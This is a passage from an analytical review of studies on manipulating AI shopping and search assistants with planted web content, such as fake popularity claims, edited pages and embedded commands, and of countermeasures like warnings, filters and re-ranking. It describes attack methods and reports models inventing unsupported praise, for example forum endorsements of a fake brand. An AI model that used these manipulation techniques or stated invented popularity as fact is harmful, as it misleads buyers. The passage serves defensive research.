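| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 → 62.5 | 92.5 → 67.0 | 64.5 → 44.0 |
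| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 → 55.5 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 83.5 → 41.5 |

In shopping, popularity claims lowered every model's accuracy by 16 to 29 percentage points. Adding irrelevant notes to a product changed the four large models' accuracy by between −3.5 and +7 points, so the popularity claim misled them, not the extra text. The hiring results are less clear-cut because irrelevant notes alone lowered the large models' accuracy by 9 to 29 points.

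The table only partly supports the strong form of the claim, that more capable models are easier to mislead. On average, the four large models lost more accuracy than the four small ones in every column, by 23 points against 18 in shopping, 15 against 6 in paper review and 19 against 8 in hiring. But the two Gemini models account for most of the gap. The other two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, lost an average of 19 points in shopping and 7 in hiring, about the same as the small models. They lost clearly more only in paper review.

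Measuring robustness by lost accuracy also makes weak models look more robust than they are. Llama 8B found the best paper in only 54% of cases without false claims, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Stronger models don't lose more accuracy with every kind of claim. When Tang and colleagues added prestigious affiliations and awards to the weaker papers, Qwen2.5-32B lost 27 points and GPT-4o lost only 10.

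A model's developer seems to matter more than its size. Google's models also had the three highest rates in SearchGEO, so their weakness here is unlikely to be pure chance. The Gemini 3 Pro figures warrant some caution. The model's accuracy on hiring cases without any added claim ranged from 56.5% to 91% between tests, while GPT-4o scored 82% in nearly all of them. Tang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also report that Gemini 3 Pro lost 24.5 points in the shopping test, but the accuracies they give differ by 28.5 points.

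Persuasion worked only when the choice was close. When the weaker candidates missed one of the three criteria, a claim of authority lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points. When they missed two, its accuracy stayed between 98% and 99% whatever text the researchers added. Someone buying a lunch box usually faces a close choice because dozens of makers sell good ones, so the false claim of popularity only has to tip the choice between similar products.

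### Badges from the shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested social proof that comes from a shop instead of a seller. They built a mock online store with eight products from one category, such as toothpaste or washing machines, and asked an AI agent to buy one for a typical person. In each round, the software shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned badges at random. The badges were therefore unrelated to product quality, so any effect on the agent's choices came from the badges themselves.

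The researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in which each feature multiplies a product's odds of selection by a fixed factor. If a product starts with a chance *p* and a feature has coefficient β, the new chance is

*p*′ = *p*e^β / (1 − *p* + *p*e^β)

The table applies this to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The rows for reviews and low stock are calculated from the published coefficients.

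| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Low-stock tag | 9.3 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

An endorsement badge from the shop roughly doubled the chance of a sale with GPT-4.1 and quadrupled it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller with the badge could have raised the price by 92% without losing sales. Doubling the number of reviews, the plainest form of social proof in the test, had a much smaller effect. The low-stock tag slightly lowered the chance of a sale with all three models, though only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. This is consistent with the results for scarcity in *Bias Beware*.

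The "Sponsored" label also made all three models less likely to choose a product, so they do discount labelled advertising. But a seller's product description carries no such label, and sellers can use it to influence these agents without lying. In a further experiment, a language model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents and was told not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the best one gained 23.6 points.

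The three models come from different developers, so the study can't compare larger and smaller versions of the same model to show whether capability makes a model more responsive to social proof. The shop's endorsement had the strongest positive effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper tier.

### Claims work better than commands

In these tests, the model compares entries in a catalogue. An assistant that searches the web instead has to build its list from whole pages, with perhaps one dishonest page among several honest ones. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* with two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger, newer Claude Sonnet 5.

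The researchers asked models for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels, wildlife tours and vegan pizza places in named cities, and saved the pages the models retrieved. For each list, they chose a real business that the model had left out or, in one case, ranked last. An attacking model then edited one saved page to try to move that business into first place. The other pages and their order stayed the same. After each attempt, the attacking model received the new ranking and could try again, up to 20 times. Each trial allowed only one of 23 kinds of edit.

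The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in none of the 160 control runs without an edit. Because a trial counted as a success if any one of 20 attempts worked, some successes could have been luck. To check, Caville and colleagues replayed each successful edit in ten fresh sessions. The business came first in 80.5% of them on average, so most of the successes were not due to luck.

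Some edits gave the model instructions for ranking the businesses, while others only made claims, such as that the business was an expert's first choice. In the page's visible text, claims put the business first in 10 of 12 trials and instructions did so in 2 of 12. Claims did better by the same margin with both models, succeeding in four of six trials with Sonnet, where instructions never succeeded, and in all six with Haiku, where instructions succeeded twice. Sonnet sometimes recognised an embedded instruction and named the page it came from, but neither model consistently identified the claims as manipulation.

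Tang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two generations of Gemini. In their shopping test, an embedded command lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 46 points, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the command than without it. But claims of popularity lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at least as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved text, but not to ignore all praise, because honest reviews contain praise too.

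### The weaker and the stronger Claude

Across SIREN's four questions, Haiku ranked the promoted business first in 39 of 62 trials and Sonnet in 23. Successful edits worked again in 93.6% of fresh sessions with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet. Multiplying the two rates gives about a 59% chance that a Haiku trial produces an edit that works in a new session, and about 22% for Sonnet.

These totals aren't a fair comparison, because each model ran its own search. On the restaurant question, Sonnet had 28 pages and Haiku 9, so the edited page was competing with roughly three times as many pages in Sonnet's results. The order of the models also varied by question. On the hotel question, Sonnet put the business first in five of eight trials and Haiku in three.

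For two of the questions, Caville and colleagues also replayed successful edits on both models with identical pages. On the pizza question, edits developed against Haiku worked in every Haiku session but only 17.5% of Sonnet sessions. Edits developed against Sonnet worked in 83.3% of Sonnet sessions and every Haiku session. On the wildlife tours question, edits developed against Haiku worked in 92% of Haiku sessions and 22% of Sonnet sessions. They could not test the edits developed against Sonnet on Haiku because Sonnet's pages were too long for Haiku to read at once.

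On the pizza question, everything that persuaded Sonnet, the stronger model, also persuaded Haiku, but most of what persuaded Haiku did not persuade Sonnet. This is better evidence against the strong form of the claim than the totals are. But it comes from two questions and one pair of models, and Sonnet ran with adaptive thinking while Haiku did not. Caville and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a uniform ordering of the two models.

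Repeated attempts could also mislead Sonnet. When the researchers tried all 23 kinds of edit on the first two questions, no first attempt worked on Sonnet, but 26% of the trials succeeded within 20 attempts. In the one trial they describe in detail, vague praise earned a tour operator only an honourable mention, but invented figures resembling its rivals' genuine review statistics moved it to first place.

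When the operator ranked second, Sonnet's answer attributed the figures to the business's own marketing. Once the operator had moved up to first, the answer stated the figures as fact, so buyers could no longer see their source.

### When popularity is good evidence

Popularity is often worth taking into account. If thousands of people have bought a lunch box and few have returned it, it probably doesn't leak. A model that ignored social proof such as sales and reviews would give worse advice, but it's a mistake for a model to treat an unchecked claim of popularity as if it were actual popularity.

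The source of a best-seller claim matters a lot, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a shop gives a best-seller badge to 30% of good products and 3% of poor ones. The badge then raises the odds that a product is good by a factor of 10. If sellers can write the same words themselves, and 40% of those without a genuine badge do so, the words appear on 58% of good products and about 42% of poor ones, and raise the odds by a factor of only 1.4. A model that still uses the factor of 10 will rank Tarnwick, the invented lunch-box brand, far too high.

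The models in *Bias Beware* saw only ten entries and couldn't search for anything else, so they couldn't check a claim of popularity. At most, they could give it less weight. On average, such a claim made up for a rating 0.27 stars lower.

The models could have checked the discounts, however, because every entry listed the price. Filandrianos and colleagues compared a product at half price with the same product at full price with a claimed discount, averaging about 26%. The claim led to more recommendations than the real price cut. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the claim raised the recommendation rate of five coffee machines by an average of 37 percentage points, while halving the price changed the rate of three machines by an average of about one point. A shopper who compared the prices would have preferred the cheaper machine, so a lack of information doesn't explain this mistake.

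Older research points to the same weakness. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A claim that everyone buys a certain lunch box is highly relevant to the question of which one to buy, even if there is no reason to believe it.

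Persuasion also works on models when it comes from the user. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models complied with 51.3% of objectionable requests when the user applied a classic persuasion technique, compared with 35.3% without one. That result doesn't show how models treat retrieved text.

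Greater capability could make a model respond more or less strongly to social proof. A model that has learned more about shopping has learned that popular products tend to be good, which would strengthen its response to claims of popularity, but also that sellers exaggerate, which would weaken it. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could test the same claim on models from one family that differ in capability, presenting it once as a badge from the shop and once in the seller's own description. A model that takes the source into account should respond much less to the seller's version.

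## Reasoning and the reasons models invent

Researchers call the thinking that a model writes out in reasoning mode its trace. In FORGE, Luo and Chen argue that reasoning about planted text tends to make a model more likely to choose the fake brand, even though reasoning generally improves results in mathematics and programming. They also argue that the model then justifies its choice by citing popularity that the text never mentioned. A controlled experiment supports the first claim, but only for two small models. The second rests on a correlation and a few examples.

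### From three reviews to a popular choice

Suppose three of ten pages about lunch boxes praise Tarnwick, the invented brand. A model without reasoning starts writing its list at once and may fill all five places with familiar brands. A model with reasoning may first go through the pages and identify the three that mention Tarnwick. It may then collect the points in Tarnwick's favour, such as a tight seal and a fair price, and compare it with the real brands on those points.

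By the time the model starts its list, its reasoning trace contains an argument for Tarnwick. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so that argument now influences the answer along with the pages. Finally, the model has to give the user a reason for its recommendation. Three pages praised the seal, but the model writes that users everywhere recommend Tarnwick.

The model could also drop the brand during the comparison if it treats its unfamiliarity with the brand as a reason for doubt. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to do either, so its overall effect has to be measured.

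### The same products with reasoning on and off

Luo and Chen ran two open-weights models on all 225 products twice, once with reasoning and once without. The pages, prompts and output settings were identical in both runs.

| Model | Fooled with reasoning (%) | Fooled without reasoning (%) | Products fooled only with reasoning | Products fooled only without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9 | 38.7 | 53 | 12 |
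| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.4 | 71.6 | 29 | 9 |

Turning reasoning off lowered the fooled rate by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 9 for GLM. Each model was tested on the same products with reasoning on and off, so the change can't be due to differences in size, training data or knowledge of brands, as it could be if a reasoning model were compared with a different model that doesn't reason. Qwen's two answers disagreed on 65 products. It was fooled only with reasoning on for 53 of them, and only with reasoning off for the other 12. If reasoning made no difference, the split should have been about even. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in a million times, and GLM's about once in 600.

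The pairing shows that the reasoning setting caused the difference, but not that deliberation did, because turning reasoning off may also change the kind of answer a model writes. GLM's answers, for example, became uniformly short. A shorter answer that names fewer brands would include the fake one less often even if the model were no more sceptical. Counting the brands in each answer would show whether the shorter answers did name fewer.

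The size of the effect is also uncertain. In FORGE's main test, where both models also reasoned, Qwen named the fake brand for 45.8% of products and GLM for 73.3%. Compared with those rates, turning reasoning off lowered the rate by only 7 points for Qwen and 2 for GLM. Qwen's rate moved by about 5 points at most in Luo and Chen's reruns with other prompts and random seeds, so a gap of 11 points between two runs of the same test is surprising, and its cause is unclear. Results were worse with reasoning on in both comparisons, but the 18-point figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

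Qwen wrote about 2,650 tokens of reasoning per answer, five times as many as GLM, and reasoning also had a larger effect on it. Luo and Chen put little weight on this pattern because it rests on only two models. GLM also had less room to get worse. Reasoning roughly doubled Qwen's odds of naming the fake brand and multiplied GLM's by 1.6, so the two effects are closer in odds than in percentages.

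Both models are small, so we can't yet draw conclusions about frontier models, the most capable ones available. Luo and Chen couldn't run the same comparison on the closed models, whose developers control reasoning through their own interfaces, or on Ministral, which has no equivalent switch. For a larger model, the closest evidence is that *Bias Beware* found reasoning made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

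### Why long traces often reject the fake

Luo and Chen sorted the six open-weights models' 1,350 answers from the main test by how each answer treated the fake brand. The fooled answers did not have the longest reasoning traces, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning makes a model easier to mislead.

| What happened to the fake brand | Answers | Median length of trace (characters) |
|---|---|---|
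| Never mentioned | 340 | 1,312 |
| Mentioned but not recommended | 307 | 7,983 |
| Recommended | 703 | 1,360 |

Any mention of the brand in the answer counts as the model being fooled, so in the 307 rejections the name must have appeared only in the trace. Those traces were about six times as long as the others. Luo and Chen conclude that how deeply a model deliberates matters, not whether it does. On their reading, a model that reasons briefly takes the brand from the pages without much scrutiny, and catches it only through sustained reasoning.

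That would explain how reasoning can both hurt and help, since the fooled rate is *u*(1 − *r*), where *u* is the rate at which models pick up the brand and *r* is the rate at which they then reject it. Across the six models, the brand came up in 1,010 of 1,350 cases, so *u* was about 75%. The models rejected it in 307 of those 1,010 cases, so *r* was about 30%. Both estimates are rough because a model may register a name without writing it down.

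Nobody can calculate *u* for a model that leaves no trace, but made-up numbers can illustrate how reasoning might affect the fooled rate. Without reasoning, a model might pick up the brand half the time (*u* = 50%) and reject it in a fifth of those cases (*r* = 20%), which gives a fooled rate of 40%. If brief reasoning raised *u* to 85% but *r* to only 33%, the fooled rate would climb to 57%. If longer reasoning then raised *r* to 60%, the fooled rate would drop to 34%, lower than with no reasoning at all.

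The trace lengths can't establish this, however. A model that has found something odd about a brand has more to write about, so the doubt may produce the long trace rather than the reverse. Long traces also mention more brands of every kind, so length alone makes an answer that leaves out the fake brand more likely to count as "mentioned but not recommended".

The six models also differ in how much they write. GLM and Ministral gave nearly half of the fooled answers, and GLM's traces are short, so part of the contrast may come from differences in how long each model usually reasons. Comparing long and short traces within each model would remove that problem.

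The output limit may have added a few false rejections. Each model could generate at most 8,192 tokens. A model that used them all on its trace would give no recommendation, and FORGE would score that as resistance. This probably explains few of the 307 cases, because traces made up 88% of the text in that group on average, which leaves room for an answer of normal length.

A better test would set the amount of reasoning instead of observing it. Researchers could give one model the same evidence bundle with several reasoning budgets and see whether the fooled rate first rises and then falls. They would need a high output limit, so that long traces leave enough tokens for the answers.

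### Praise without a source

One FORGE query is a request for the five screen protectors most worth buying. Luo and Chen put an invented brand, Langyu, on the top three pages. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second, called it "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese technology forum), and added that the product had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked Langyu first, as the king of value and reputation, and wrote that reviews and user forums often named it the top choice. OpenAI's o4-mini recommended only real brands.

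According to Luo and Chen, none of these claims appears on the three edited pages. They call social proof that the model supplies itself "invented social proof". To see how common it is, they searched the models' answers for fourteen typical phrases. Answers in which the model was fooled contained these phrases 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers in which it resisted, and contained hedging phrases less often.

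The screen-protector answers also praise real brands. Opus ranked the real brand Shanmo first, calling it the best value and citing strong sales and a good reputation on several shopping platforms. DeepSeek wrote that Ugreen, another real brand, ranked near the top of a large retailer's list and that users recommended it as cheap and good. These models may cite popularity to justify any product in a short list, in which case the praise for Langyu would be a habit of style and not a response to being fooled.

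The phrase count doesn't rule this out. It compares fooled answers with other answers, when the useful comparison is between the fake item and the real items in the same list. If Langyu received unsupported praise in 40% of lists and each real brand in 38%, the models would be inventing popularity for everything. If the real brands' figure were 10%, something about the fake brand would be prompting the invention. (Both sets of numbers are made up.)

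A phrase count also includes social proof that the model did not invent. A page may state that a product sells well, and an answer that repeats the statement would add to the count. Fooled answers also come disproportionately from certain markets, above all dining. An answer about noodle shops is more likely to mention local favourites than an answer about phones, which can discuss processors and cameras. Unless the comparison holds the category fixed, restaurants alone could produce a large difference.

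Even the Langyu example is somewhat ambiguous. Luo and Chen checked the claims against only the three edited pages, but the models also read seven others, which may have contained some of the wording about other brands. The edit had also made Langyu the most prominent brand on three separate pages, so DeepSeek's statement that several sites named it as a top choice is exaggerated but not baseless. The remark about technical communities is more likely to be pure invention, if none of the ten pages came from a technical forum.

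FORGE's design allows a cleaner check, because the same model can also answer from the original pages about real brands. If it invents the same forum support for a real brand, the invention isn't caused by the brand being fake. Luo and Chen could start with the answers they already have from unedited pages.

### Does the praise influence the choice?

Luo and Chen write that a fooled model is "actively building a case" for the fake brand. Their wording suggests that the model's invented claims about the brand's popularity contribute to the mistake, but the data show only that the two occur together.

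The stronger reading is doubtful for the published examples because the brand's name comes before the praise in both lists. A language model writes in order, so a sentence about Langyu's reputation can't have caused the model to write "Langyu" earlier. The praise could have influenced the choice only if a similar claim had already appeared in the trace, and the phrase count doesn't show whether one had.

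Researchers could test whether invented claims of popularity lead a model to list the fake brand by using an open-weights model, whose reasoning trace they can read and edit. They would have the model reason about a fixed set of ten pages and stop it just before it wrote its list. They would then make two copies of the trace. In one, they would delete every claim of popularity that none of the pages supports, and in the other, the same amount of unrelated text. The model would finish its answer from each copy. If the invented claims drive the choice, the fake brand should appear less often when they are missing. Equal rates would mean that the model chose the brand for other reasons.

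The invented reason matters to a buyer in either case. A buyer who reads that forums constantly recommend Tarnwick gets a false reason to trust the brand. They also don't learn that it "appears on three of the ten pages I found," which is weak evidence they could have judged for themselves.

### Where reasoning protects a model

Other research found that reasoning makes models harder to mislead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven language models try to persuade one another, and tested some of them both with and without reasoning. The main test used MMLU, a large collection of four-choice questions on school and university subjects. One model argued for a wrong answer to a question that the other had already answered correctly. The second model then read the argument and chose again.

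Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B were each tested with reasoning on and off. With it on, they adopted the wrong answer less often, by an average of 3.4 percentage points when they saw only the persuader's message and 10.4 points when they also saw its trace. Simply telling ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less.

Differences in the tasks are more likely than model size or developer to explain FORGE's opposite result. In the quiz, the model had already shown that it could find the right answer, and reasoning gave it a chance to find it again. With Tarnwick there is no such answer, so more reasoning can't help the model find it. Hunyuan has only 7 billion parameters, so FORGE's result can't simply mean that reasoning harms small models. The developer isn't an obvious explanation either, since both studies include a Qwen model.

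The studies also differ in what the model did without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues told the model to reply with a single letter, so with reasoning off it had to decide immediately. In FORGE, a model with reasoning off still wrote a list with brief reasons. The quiz also attributed the wrong answer to another participant and told the model to answer from its own knowledge, while FORGE supplied the misleading pages as material for the recommendation. This gave the model more reason to dispute the wrong answer in the quiz than the pages in FORGE.

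A recommendation has no single correct answer, so Zhao and colleagues' tests on matters of opinion may be more relevant to shopping than their quiz. The models changed their answers more readily on matters of opinion, but reasoning still helped in a smaller test with a five-point scale of agreement. When Qwen2.5-7B argued for a position, Hunyuan moved 87% of the way towards it without reasoning and 53% with reasoning. The protection from reasoning therefore doesn't depend entirely on the model knowing a fact. However, the models already held views on these questions, whereas a model has no view on Tarnwick until it reads the pages.

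Reasoning helped on average in these tests, but it could also lead to the wrong answer. One question asked which animal's influenza viruses have caused most pandemics, and the persuader argued for humans, on the grounds that a virus must adapt to humans before it can cause a pandemic. In its reasoning trace, the persuaded model restated the argument, kept returning to its examples and ended with the persuader's answer. Luo and Chen describe a very similar process.

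The results also count against the strong form of the claim that more capable models are easier to mislead. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by mathematical ability and found that the same persuader generally had more success with the weaker ones.

### Reasons that needn't make sense

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues raises doubt about how much the reasoning in a trace contributes to persuasion. With Hunyuan-7B as persuader, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the wrong answer 46.3% of the time when it saw only the message and 65.8% when it also saw the persuader's trace. The researchers then replaced the trace with text of the same length. The rate was 61.6% with random tokens and 70.9% with one repeated sentence stating the conclusion.

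Content made some difference. A trace that another model had written about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, below the rate with no trace. But much of the effect came from length and repetition. In a later version, when the researchers filled the space with meaningless padding and stated the conclusion only once, the rate was about 73%.

In these tests, the model read another model's trace, not its own. If its own trace has a similar effect, the model's arguments for Tarnwick may matter less than they seem to. Copying the name and the verdict from three pages into the trace would repeat them several times, and that repetition alone might change the model's choice. Researchers could check this by making the same substitution in a FORGE trace, replacing the arguments with padding and keeping the brand names.

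### Longer reasoning and irrelevant details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. In one simple task, they told the model that it had two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two, but between the statement and the question they inserted one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code.

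They varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up, they asked the model for a particular amount, from none to several thousand tokens. In the other, they let it reason freely, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter traces with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As its traces grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the mathematical distractors and to about 80% with computer code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only when it chose its own trace length, not when the researchers set the budget. A model may write more because it has already made a mistake, so long traces may be a result of errors rather than their cause. The same problem applies to FORGE's long traces. The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger for Opus,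 because its accuracy fell in both set-ups.

OpenAI's o3 was a partial exception. With the mathematical distractors, its accuracy stayed about level when the researchers set the reasoning budget and fell slightly when they didn't. With code, its accuracy improved with longer reasoning when they set the budget. The effect of reasoning thus differs between developers, as does susceptibility to planted brands. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so current models may behave differently.

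In the traces, the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt, which may be why accuracy fell. A model that was equally thorough when shopping would include a brand from the third page in its comparison. But the distractors were irrelevant to the question, while a favorable review of Tarnwick is relevant to choosing a lunch box, so a model that learned to ignore irrelevant text would still read the review.

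Another of Gema and colleagues' tasks is closer to planted content because its misleading evidence looks relevant. The models had to predict grades from several pieces of information, some of which were plausible but poor predictors. With longer reasoning, some models abandoned sensible initial assumptions and relied on these poor predictors instead. Worked examples in the prompt, which a shopper's question lacks, largely corrected the error, probably because they showed the models which information mattered.

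Gema and colleagues also tested tasks from the inverse-scaling contest, on which larger models do worse, but longer reasoning did little harm there. Larger size and longer reasoning therefore seem to cause different mistakes, so we can't assume that a finding about reasoning mode applies to larger models.

The three studies are compatible if reasoning helps when the model can recall or work out something that contradicts the misleading text, and hurts when it mainly gives that text more influence. Luo and Chen's paired runs could test this explanation. If it is right, reasoning should do less harm for phones, where a model knows the leading brands, than in markets where it knows few. Dining would be a poor choice for the less familiar market, because Qwen3.5-9B named the fake restaurant for 14 of 15 queries in the main test, which leaves almost no room for reasoning to make the result worse.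 Supplements, at 9 of 15, would be better, but the test would need more products in each category.

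## What countermeasures achieve and cost

Every countermeasure against planted content rests on an assumption about why models repeat it, so testing the countermeasure also tests the assumption. A warning to be sceptical should work if models already have grounds to doubt an unfamiliar brand and only need a reminder. Luo and Chen tried such a warning on all twelve models in FORGE, and the average fooled rate went up.

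### A warning that backfired

The warning told the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources, and to give such brands less weight or exclude them. Everything else stayed the same, including the three edited pages among the ten.

| Model | Fooled without the warning (%) | Fooled with the warning (%) | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 84 | +44 |
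| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 80 | +32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 44 | +31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 51 | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| o4-mini | 28 | 30 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 53 | +1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73 | 72 | −1 |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37 | 30 | −7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46 | 38 | −8 |

Adding the warning raised the average rate at which models named the fake brand by 10.5 percentage points. The six closed models got worse by 24 points on average, while the six open ones improved by about 3. In all three sibling pairs, the larger model responded worse to the warning than the smaller one. Opus and Sonnet were about level without the warning, but Opus named the fake brand far more often than Sonnet with it. The larger Qwen still did better than the smaller one, but its lead shrank from 15 points to 7. On these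 figures, a developer who added the warning would do the most harm to its more capable models.

Luo and Chen think the warning works like reasoning, by making a model examine a name it would otherwise have passed over. They point out that it did most harm in markets where models usually resist, adding 32 percentage points for phones and computers but only 6 for dining. But the rate for dining was already 82%, so it had little room to get worse. The comparison with reasoning also fits poorly with the results for Qwen3.5-9B, the model that reasoning harmed more in their paired test but that the warning helped most.

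They also write that the warning amplifies whatever a model would do without it, so fooled rates rise most in models that start with low ones. But amplifying the behaviour of a model that usually resists should make it resist more. The pattern is also weak, since the correlation between a model's fooled rate without the warning and the change in that rate with it is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with twelve models.

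A simpler explanation is that the models followed the warning. It makes agreement between sources the test of an unfamiliar brand, and the fake brand passes because it appears on three pages by different writers. In Luo and Chen's counts, 49% of the real brands the models recommended appeared on fewer than three of the ten pages. The figure averages 55% for the closed models and 42% for the open ones, so the test could remove a larger share of the closed models' real brands. A model that followed the instruction closely might drop a good lunch-box maker that has one review and keep Tarnwick, which has three.

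If so, the larger siblings may have done worse because they follow instructions better, without being any more gullible. This doesn't explain why Sonnet, which presumably follows instructions well too, hardly changed. Repeating the test with the fake brand on only one page would help settle the question. The warning should then lower the fooled rate if following instructions was the cause, but still raise it if the harm comes from drawing attention to the name.

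The scoring may also have exaggerated the harm, because it counts any mention of the fake name as a failure. An answer that recommended five real brands and said it left out Tarnwick for lack of evidence would fail. Luo and Chen checked for such answers in the main test and found hardly any. They searched all 1,154 answers scored as fooled for warning phrases and found ten that contained any. They inspected eight of the ten, and none actually warned against the brand.

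But they report no such check on the answers written under the sceptical prompt, when a model is most likely to explain what it has excluded. They also don't report the fake brand's position in those answers, so a brand that the model moved from first place to fifth, as instructed, would be counted the same as one that stayed first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's increase amounts to about 99 answers, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. Without that check, the 44 pp figure shows that the name appeared more often, but not how much more often Gemini recommended it.

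### Filters that delete real brands

Luo and Chen also tested two filters that delete brands from a finished answer. One, the prior filter, keeps a brand only if the same model named it when asked the question without any web pages. It removed the fake brand in 95% of cases on the six open models, but it also deleted 68% of the real brands.

That loss shows how many of the recommendations came from the pages, but it overstates how many of the brands the model didn't know. The filter kept only the five brands per product that each model had named from memory, so it may have deleted others the model knew. Asking the model whether it recognises each brand might preserve more of them, if the model could answer reliably. Either filter would still remove good brands launched after the model's training, which would undo much of the benefit of searching.

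The agreement filter keeps a brand only if it appears on at least four of the ten pages. It caught the fake brand in 90% of cases but also deleted 63% of the real brands. On average, it would leave one or two of the real makers from a list with Tarnwick and four real ones. The filter's success also depends on how many pages the attacker edits. With a threshold of three pages, it caught only 2% of the fakes and still deleted 49% of the real brands, so an attacker who managed to edit a fourth page would get past the four-page threshold.

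Capability doesn't predict which models lose the most real brands to either filter. The small GLM model lost 79% of its real brands to the prior filter and the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 70%, but the three Qwen models lost only 62–64%. The agreement filter deleted about 68% of real brands from the closed models' answers and 57% from the open models', probably because the closed models relied less on brands that several pages mention.

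### Putting forum pages last

Re-ranking the pages by who controls them has smaller drawbacks. In the page-order experiment, Luo and Chen put pages from news organisations and brands' own sites first, shops next and user-generated pages last. This order lowered the fooled rate of the six open models from 50.4% to 42.1%.

The net figure combines corrected answers and new failures. With the original order, about 681 of 1,350 answers were fooled. Re-ranking corrected 219 of these, almost a third, but caused 106 new failures, leaving 568. The net reduction was therefore 113 answers, or 17% of the original failures.

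Luo and Chen attribute the new failures to edited pages that moved up in the ranking. The re-ranking promotes shops and magazines, and some of the three edited pages belong to such sites. Random variation may also explain some of the changes. A second run with the original order would show how many answers change by chance.

Re-ranking helped Ministral most, by 16.9 percentage points, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 11.6 and GLM at 9.8. The three Qwen models gained about 4 on average. The benefit didn't depend on size in any obvious way, since DeepSeek is by far the largest of the six models and Ministral is one of the smallest. Luo and Chen did not test re-ranking on closed models. Re-ranking might work better against real attackers than it did in FORGE, because they mostly post where anyone can, but it would also give them a reason to move to shop listings or paid articles.

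### Blocking forums and screening their text

Zhang and colleagues went further and blocked user-generated sites. They ran the research agent Co-STORM on 176 questions with and without eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Without them, the agent used 10.2 web pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search again to replace the blocked pages.

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss is tiny. A language model that graded coverage, novelty, relevance and depth gave an average of 4.26 out of 5 with blocking and 4.30 without. They reply that such grades mostly reflect how well the agent writes, so they may miss the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but the true loss would then be unknown and could still be small. A better test would be to ask people who wanted to cancel a Comcast subscription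 which report helped them more. Blocking a fixed list of platforms also leaves attackers free to use any other site with a comment box.

Screening each piece of text would be less drastic. A common screen uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It catches attacks made of garbled strings, which have very high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 search snippets with planted text to 300 clean ones and found that the planted ones had lower perplexity, because a language model had written the planted text in smooth prose. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore discard real people's comments and keep the advertisement.

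A filter that looked for unusually smooth text would do poorly. The best of three measures had an AUROC of 0.675. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random planted text a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having a language model read every retrieved page might work better, but it would increase the number of model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it read only user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not test the method's accuracy.

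They also checked whether finished reports reveal the attack. A report with the planted brand resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other. This comparison favors the attacker because two reports on the same question should be alike anyway. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Still, the attack is probably hard to detect this way, because one added recommendation changes very little of a long report. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, so they can't show whether blocking or screening helps a stronger model more.

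### How much manipulation a detector leaves

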